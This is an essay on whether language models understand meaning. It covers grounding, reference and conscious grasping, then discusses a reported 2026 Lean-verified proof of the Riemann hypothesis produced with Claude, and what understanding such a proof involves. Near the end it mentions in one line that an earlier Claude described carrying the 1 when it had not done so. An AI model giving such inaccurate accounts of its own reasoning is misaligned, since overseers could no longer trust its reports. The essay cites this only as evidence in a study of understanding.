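*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that provide better evidence. In one, researchers found that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that resembles how people perceive colours. In the other, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a grid made of text characters and a few examples of words such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when they rotated the whole grid. It failed when they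 scrambled the directions, so it seems to have relied on how the directions relate to one another.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one world. If a model knew only how "left", "right" and every other word relate to one another, what it knew would be equally true of a mirror image of our world, where most people write with the other hand and have their hearts on the other side. Something besides the relations has to determine which world the words are about. A few examples might be enough, which would explain why GPT-3 needed so few, but they have to come from outside the relations.

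Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, a part that matters for some words but not others. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if someone put one in front of it, so it lacks part of the concept. But people who had never heard of hydrogen also lacked part of the concept of water, and the word still meant something to them.

However, conceptual role is also a demanding standard, because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, such theories traditionally require sensitivity to what follows from what. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent, unless both facts were in the prompt. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Van Duijn and colleagues report that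 reasoning models do much better, although likely answers still help them. If a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, a model has that meaning only to the extent that it reasons well.

The grounding objection is also much stronger for "coconut" than for "thirteen". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" and "or" may consist entirely of relations. Numbers are more disputed, but an explanation of why the even rows are dropped involves only halving, doubling, adding and remainders. A child may first see that six 2s make three 4s by pushing coconuts together. Once she has seen it, it is hard to say how handling more coconuts would improve her understanding.

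### Borrowed contact

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. They learned the word from others, most of whom had learned it the same way, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can be another link in such a chain. Its training text was shaped by people's dealings with the world, so the model's states have a causal connection to uranium, though a very indirect one.

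A causal connection isn't enough for meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't *mean* fire the way the word "fire" does, and it can't misrepresent fire. Many philosophers therefore also require a history of selection or learning, like the history that made pumping blood the heart's function. Evolution favoured certain neurons in the visual system because they fire when an edge is in view, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

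It is harder to say what a language model's states are supposed to do. Training a model to predict the next token sets a standard, but that standard is other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback adds a standard outside the text, because raters judge outputs partly by whether they are true. Producing true statements then becomes one of the model's functions, and a false statement about uranium fails to fulfill it. They also suggest that instructions and examples in a prompt might sometimes set a similar standard, but only for as long as the prompt lasts.

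Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, disagrees, because this later training seems mainly to control a model's output and leave its internal representations largely unchanged. Earlier GPT models handled meanings similarly without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that something can acquire a new function without changing internally, as a stone does when someone starts using it as a paperweight.

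A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If they share a mistake, training rewards it. This makes it unclear whether the model's function is to state truths or what raters will accept, much as in Putnam's example of dogs and their meat. Arithmetic is a better case because a program can check whether 13 × 24 is 312 without relying on raters.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a model understands. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to the world, if this isn't evidence that the model understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it isn't. Neurons that detect edges, for example, don't understand edges. Contact with the world might give a model something to understand, but that wouldn't be enough for the model to understand it.

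### Pictures, tools and actions

Many current models learn from images as well as text, and some can act. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient to solve the grounding problem.

They imagine that millions of people have implants from birth that record everything they see, hear and do. A network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds, and can eventually continue any of them convincingly. It has learned how words go with sights and movements, but only by relating recordings to one another, and it has never touched anything either. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP ties words to pictures, but they think nothing in this training gave it the function of describing how things are.

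SayCan, an early system, connected a language model to a robot that could move physical objects. If someone asked for an apple, the language model would break the request into steps such as finding one and picking it up. But nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's results did not change the model. In another experiment, a program explored a simulated room, received the name of each object it looked at ("This is a dax"), and then earned rewards for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its words referred to the simulated objects.

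The critics' argument is therefore weaker against models that learn from what they do. An agent is a model run by a program that lets it act and see the results. It might delete a file and then see that the file no longer opens. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is the kind of link between perception and action that the critics asked for. They add that the feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the weights only if developers use it in later training. They know of no study of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words.

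For a word like "file", the model's position seems no worse than ours. We know computer files by what happens when we open, copy and delete them, not by touch, and a model acting as an agent can do all of that.

### Is grasping a conscious state?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that only a being that could have conscious thoughts can have thoughts about anything. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because that belief could become conscious. If Searle is right, a machine that could never be conscious can't think about anything, even if it has cameras and arms.

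Searle's reason was that we think of a thing in a particular way. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff, and Searle didn't think that behaviour or neurons alone could determine which one the man wants. This is close to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. But Kripke's sceptic already lets the woman consult all her conscious experiences, so it is hard to see how consciousness would help.

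Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, makes a more direct case. He starts with people who know a fact and later come to grasp it. Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows the risks, but quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. A pupil knows that the sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the earth, and grasps this better by picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but seems to grasp this only when she first sees something red.

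Bourget concludes that to grasp something at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that thing as its content. The main rival view, that grasping is an ability to make inferences, is much closer to Hills's list of abilities.

One of his objections to that rival is that any statement has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many of them. Measuring someone's grasp by the share of consequences she can draw would therefore mean that nobody grasps anything, while counting whatever she could infer as a perfect reasoner would mean that everybody grasps everything. A defender could reply that only some inferences matter, such as those about dividing by three, but would then have to explain which ones and why.

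Another objection is that people can infer a great deal from a fact without grasping it. The volume of the sun is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can work out from this that the sun is bigger than his house and too big to use as a tennis ball, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. If someone changed the exponent from 18 to 19, nothing in his mind would seem different.

Bourget thinks that we handle large numbers mostly by handling symbols. It is easy to see that 7 × 100 = 700, but much harder to see the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, even for someone who knows both notations. He argues that the notation wouldn't matter if we grasped the numbers themselves. He concludes that we grasp only the symbols and rules, which let us "emulate thinkers that grasp these facts".

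That is awkward for people, because it is roughly what Searle says the operator does with Chinese. Suppose the woman who understands halving and doubling uses the method on two forty-digit numbers. She can't picture either number, and by Bourget's standard she hardly grasps them. But she knows why she crosses out the even rows, and would know what to change if she divided by three instead. So understanding why a method works can't require consciously grasping every number in it. At most, she needs to be conscious of how the halving and the doubling are connected.

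Bourget's example of a proof comes closest to this. You have checked every line and know that the conclusion follows, but you don't *see* that it does until you have gone through the proof several more times. Something in your experience seems to change then. You can probably also do things you couldn't do before, such as rebuilding the proof from its main idea or saying where it would fail without one of its assumptions. Because the experience and the abilities usually arrive together, you can't tell from the example which of them the understanding consists in.

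### Understanding that nobody is thinking about

People understand many things they aren't thinking about. The woman still understands multiplication when she is asleep, and she may fill in her columns correctly while thinking about lunch.

Bourget accepts this. He says that a person can grasp something without thinking about it if she is disposed to grasp it consciously when she needs to. Even during a conversation, we are conscious of only a small part of what we mean and fill in the rest if somebody asks. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes a later statement of the view, which says that we grasp things to the extent that our thoughts are "grounded in experience, whether occurrent or non-occurrent".

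This answers the objection but makes the role of consciousness harder to identify. When we say that the sleeping woman understands, we could equally mean that she could explain the method if we woke her. Bourget also suggests that people may have many conscious experiences of thinking that they never notice. If he is right, we can't easily check whether someone had the required experience, and we couldn't use a lack of signs of experience to show that a model had none.

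A different objection is that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is right. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling often comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they expected an outcome once they know it. The people who overrated how well they understood zips and locks had this feeling too.

Bourget replies that he never said grasping was a feeling *that one understands*. To grasp that smoking is dangerous is to experience its being dangerous, and a feeling of understanding may or may not come with that experience. This seems a good defence of his theory, but it won't help a learner who wants to know whether she has understood, since she could easily mistake one experience for the other.

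Bourget also says that people can grasp false claims. People who grasp Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would still have grasped it if it turned out to be wrong. So the driver who blames the parking brake when the fault is in the engine may grasp his explanation perfectly and consciously, but he still doesn't understand why the car is straining.

### Where opinion stood in 2026

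Researchers were still far from agreement in 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues call the field deeply divided, citing a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The respondents were mainly people who build and study such systems, so the survey is little evidence of what philosophers think, and many respondents had not yet seen anything like current models. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence, and that the dispute is partly about words.

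Philosophers also disagree about what understanding is. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, says that philosophers of mind and philosophers of science have very different views of how understanding relates to explanation. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, endorses Bourget's arguments that grasping is a matter of experience, not inference.

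Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. According to Lin, current models have a good deal of the first within limited areas and none of the second. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether models understand. Searle would say that functional understanding isn't understanding at all, and Lin asserts, but doesn't show, that models have no conscious experience.

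Knut Nordby, a vision scientist whom Bourget quotes, saw no colours at all. He knew the physics of colour thoroughly, and how the receptors in the eye respond to it, but wrote that none of this could help him "understand the true nature of colours". Someone with his knowledge could still explain, without having seen red, why a ripe tomato looks different from an unripe one to most people, and work out what would happen under a different lamp. But Nordby was conscious and had seen tomatoes in shades of grey, so his case leaves open whether something that had never experienced anything could understand the explanation as he did.

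## What follows when a correct answer arrives that no person understands?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude. He offered about 17 million lines of computer code instead of a paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he added in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

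Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while an estimate that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes. Riemann connected the errors in such estimates with the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

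which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the larger its real part, the faster the wave grows. If the hypothesis is true, Gauss's estimate can never be far out. At a million it could be wrong by no more than about 550, and it is actually wrong by 129.

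### Six weeks of work and a day of checking

Alpöge started from an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler method. To show that certain equations don't have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. But a zero is repeated only if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

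According to Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had a toy problem in which some new ideas worked well, and he next steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied steps that left him "in awe". He singles out one that imitates repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts if *X* is a million, and Alpöge commented, "And yet, what else could it be?"

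Work on the proof ran from 6 October to 16 November, with the main breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The day after the release, two groups that develop the programming language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed a joint statement. They said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, and they certified "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

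Alpöge had also mentioned a version in ordinary mathematical language of more than 250,000 pages, and said it would be wrong to post such unreadable "slop". Many news reports repeated the number. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later said it was a joke and that he finds enormous numbers funny, so we can't use the figure to estimate how long a readable proof would be. He was apparently serious when he admitted that the code "is full of garbage", though it passes the checks.

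### What the checks establish

To verify a proof formally, someone writes the theorem and every step in an unambiguous language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. If one step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. This holds whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

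The kernel could have a bug, so people have written independent versions, which are unlikely to share the same mistake. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran Alpöge's 175,187 files through several checkers. One took less than half an hour and another just over three minutes. He also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and didn't assume the hypothesis at any step.

A checker can't verify that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. In Lean, for example, you can prove that 1/2 = 0, because division of whole numbers drops the remainder, just as the halving column turns 13 into 6. The proof is correct, but the result isn't about fractions. In the Riemann case, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before the proof existed, and Sutherland and the Lean groups confirmed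 that Alpöge's theorem used it.

The kernel also treats all valid steps alike. You could prove that 13 × 24 = 312 by adding up thirteen 24s, by halving and doubling, or by working out 14 × 24 and subtracting 24. Lean would accept any of these proofs, even with irrelevant calculations added. It wouldn't identify the step that explains why the even rows are crossed out in halving and doubling. A mathematician who reads "correct" on the screen has excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but understands no better why it is true.

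Checking a proof can help people understand it if they do the rewriting themselves. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that in 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. The part that worried him most passed after half a year, and Scholze wrote that the project had taught him what really made the argument work. Unlike Alpöge, who was sure of his proof before he understood most of it, Scholze began with a proof he mostly understood and wanted to confirm that it was correct.

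### Using a theorem nobody can explain

Mathematicians can still use the result immediately. They have already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption. Some of them assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of similar functions, and Alpöge's code proves that too.

One is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, it involves trying a simple calculation with each number up to 2(ln *n*)², where *n* is the number you want to test and ln is the natural logarithm. If *n* has about a hundred digits, that means roughly 106,000 trials. If *n* passes them all, it is certainly prime, provided the generalised hypothesis holds. A programmer can now rely on this test without knowing anything about theta lifts, much as the rote calculator relies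 on halving and doubling. (Programmers already had another test, discovered in 2002, that doesn't depend on the hypothesis.)

But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use on other problems. In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between seemingly unconnected areas.

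### Was it wrong to release it?

Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one didn't fully understand. Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces that part of the newspaper's report. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an understandable account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

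Anthropic had been more cautious a few months earlier. In August, Claude produced a smaller result about the zeta function and wrote it up as a paper. Anthropic explained that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research. The paper names Claude as its author, but they took responsibility for communicating it.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge with an image borrowed from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto. In a library of every possible book, Alpöge had found the one containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, but he never claimed to be its author in the usual way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. This defense seems a good reply to anyone who accuses Alpöge of pretending to know more than he did, since he admitted his ignorance in the note itself. It's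 a weaker reply to the complaint that he left the explaining to others. Still, if he had kept the code to himself until he understood it, nobody else could have started.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a rival 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis and did not use AI. Conrad had supervised Masullo's doctoral thesis and had spent months examining the manuscript, which he considered credible. Masullo himself said it wasn't ready to submit, and an earlier attempt of his had failed.

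Readers know that every step in Alpöge's code is right, but they often have nobody to ask why a step is there. They can ask Masullo about any step in his proof, but can't yet be sure that all of them are right. If his manuscript turns out to contain a serious gap, then, like the driver who blamed the parking brake, he will have had a detailed explanation that was wrong.

### The four-colour theorem

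Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. If some maps needed five colours, at least one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that whenever a map containing one of these arrangements needs five colours, a smaller map does too. That contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. A computer took more than a thousand hours to work through the arrangements, and nobody could check all its work by hand.

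In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this as a proof changed what mathematicians meant by the word. He thought a proof had always been something a person could survey, which means going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it is right. He imagined a community on Mars with a mathematical genius called Simon, who proves many results in the usual way, then begins to announce others without a proof that anyone else can follow. The Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was the same sort of argument, although we have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon.

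Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveying isn't part of what a proof is. On his view, the computer changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what "proof" means. That seems right to me only about whether a proof is valid. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true still has to follow the argument.

Lean resolves most of Tymoczko's worry. Nobody can survey 17 million lines, but people can read the short kernel that checks them and compare the results of kernels written by different people. In this respect, the Riemann proof was more secure after one day than Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was after 28 years. Nobody had checked their programs this way in 1976, and Georges Gonthier did not announce a formal verification of the theorem until 2005.

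Appel and Haken understood their argument better than Alpöge understood the Riemann proof. They knew exactly why it worked and what the computer had to check, and they could explain the plan to a student in an afternoon. Alpöge could explain where his plan came from, but by his own account he had not mastered some of its central parts.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston took the dispute over the four-colour theorem as a sign that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought the dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", which The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes.

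Thurston had learned this partly from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field, although plenty of interesting problems remained. He came to think that his papers had given them his results but not the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing how he thought, and many people joined him. So a person can also leave others with theorems they don't understand, but Thurston had the understanding and could pass it on once he saw the problem.

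### What Tao and de Moura think is missing

Tao's view is close to Thurston's. *The New Indian Express* quotes him comparing Alpöge and Claude's work to "strip-mining the landscape", which yields all the fruits and leaves the land barren. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he has also written that a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that surrounds a person's proof. Someone who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and her write-up of the one that succeeds reflects what she learned.

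Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three on their own. He may be too pessimistic about explanation. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, asks a model for the main ideas of an AI-written proof before he works out the details himself, and Tao has used a chatbot in a similar way.

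Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was more relaxed in an October interview, before the Riemann proof appeared. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he points out that people who don't trust his checker can build their own. He also compares AI to the calculator, which probably upset those who were good at mental arithmetic but benefited humanity. The comparison works for checking but less well for understanding, because people already knew why long multiplication worked when they started using calculators for it.

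### Turning the code into an explanation

Mathematicians began to work on an explanation at once. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, had written a 265-page guide with some help from AI, but one central step still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. A week later, Datta reported that a team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. He doesn't name the team, and no other report seems to confirm the figure. If the figure is right, most of the code was unnecessary. But a short proof can still be hard to understand, just as the halving rule is short but not self-explanatory.

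The shortest attempt came on 2 December, when Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if a running total of these values never grows faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing so widely that the total would exceed that rate of growth.

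A mathematician who follows this knows why the limit would be enough, but not why the primes satisfy it. Holtz leaves that part, the hardest in the proof, to the Lean code. The mathematician's understanding is therefore partial, and it rests on an explanation that came partly from a model, since Holtz wrote the note with ChatGPT's help. Readers don't need to know whether ChatGPT understood the argument, because they can check the six pages themselves.

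An earlier case gives some reason for optimism. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that it was horribly written, but within weeks he said he could summarise the argument in half a page. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the October proof mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with, whereas the new one seemed to use "completely different ingredients". The new proof could therefore take much longer to explain.

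### Who understood the proof on the day of its release?

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians could be sure it was right, "but we just don't know what the proof is". Litt said no human understood the proof yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Alpöge understood some of it. He knew Stepanov's argument and the toy problem, and he could say what the chain of theta lifts was for. His question about √*X*, "what else could it be?", suggests that he saw why that length was natural once Claude had proposed it, but almost any answer can seem obvious afterwards. One could test how much he grasped by asking him, without Claude, what would go wrong if the chain were only as long as the cube root of *X*. He also expects the method to prove a still more general hypothesis. If he can correctly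 predict which steps will have to change, he understands a good deal about why the method works.

It is harder to judge whether Claude understood the proof. It can't have memorised it, because no proof existed before, and the chain of √*X* lifts suggests that it grasped how Stepanov's argument depends on repeated zeros. But a system that makes thousands of suggestions and keeps those that survive checking can find a good one without knowing why it is good. Alpöge's note describes the successes, and a full record of the failed suggestions would help to show whether Claude was reasoning or mostly trying things out.

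Lean makes a better test possible. Researchers could give Claude altered versions of the argument and ask which ones still work, and why, without letting it run any checks. They could then try to settle the answers in Lean, even where no person knows them. If Claude was usually right about the changes and its reasons led to working repairs, that would be strong evidence it understood the proof. Researchers could also look inside the network for a state that represents repeated zeros, and see whether altering it changed the steps Claude proposed. A fluent explanation would be much weaker evidence, because an earlier Claude described carrying the 1 when it had not done so. For now, outsiders can't easily run these tests, because Alpöge's announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove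 Riemann Hypothesis*.

"Claude" could also mean several things here. The code is about 239 million bytes, probably more than the model could take in at once, so perhaps no single run of the network ever processed the whole proof. If anything understood all of it, the best candidate might be a larger system that includes the model, its stored files, Lean and perhaps Alpöge. One could test that system by questioning it as a whole, but good answers wouldn't show that Alpöge understood them.

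Whether a proof checker understands a proof is easy to judge, because people know exactly how the checker works. It would apply the same few rules to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as to a proof that 1/2 = 0. If someone deletes a necessary line, it reports an error but can't explain the line's purpose or suggest another way to complete the proof. In this it resembles Searle's operator, though he at least understands his rules. Someone who thinks that a checker understands proofs would need to explain what it does that it couldn't do without understanding them.

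A group of mathematicians might understand the proof before any one of them does. One person could master the theta lifts and another the sums over primes, and each could explain a part to the others. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that such an effort could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000. The group would understand the proof in a useful sense if, for any question about the argument, some member could answer it and the others could follow the answer. In early December, they would still have had to go back to the code when asked why Holtz's limit holds.
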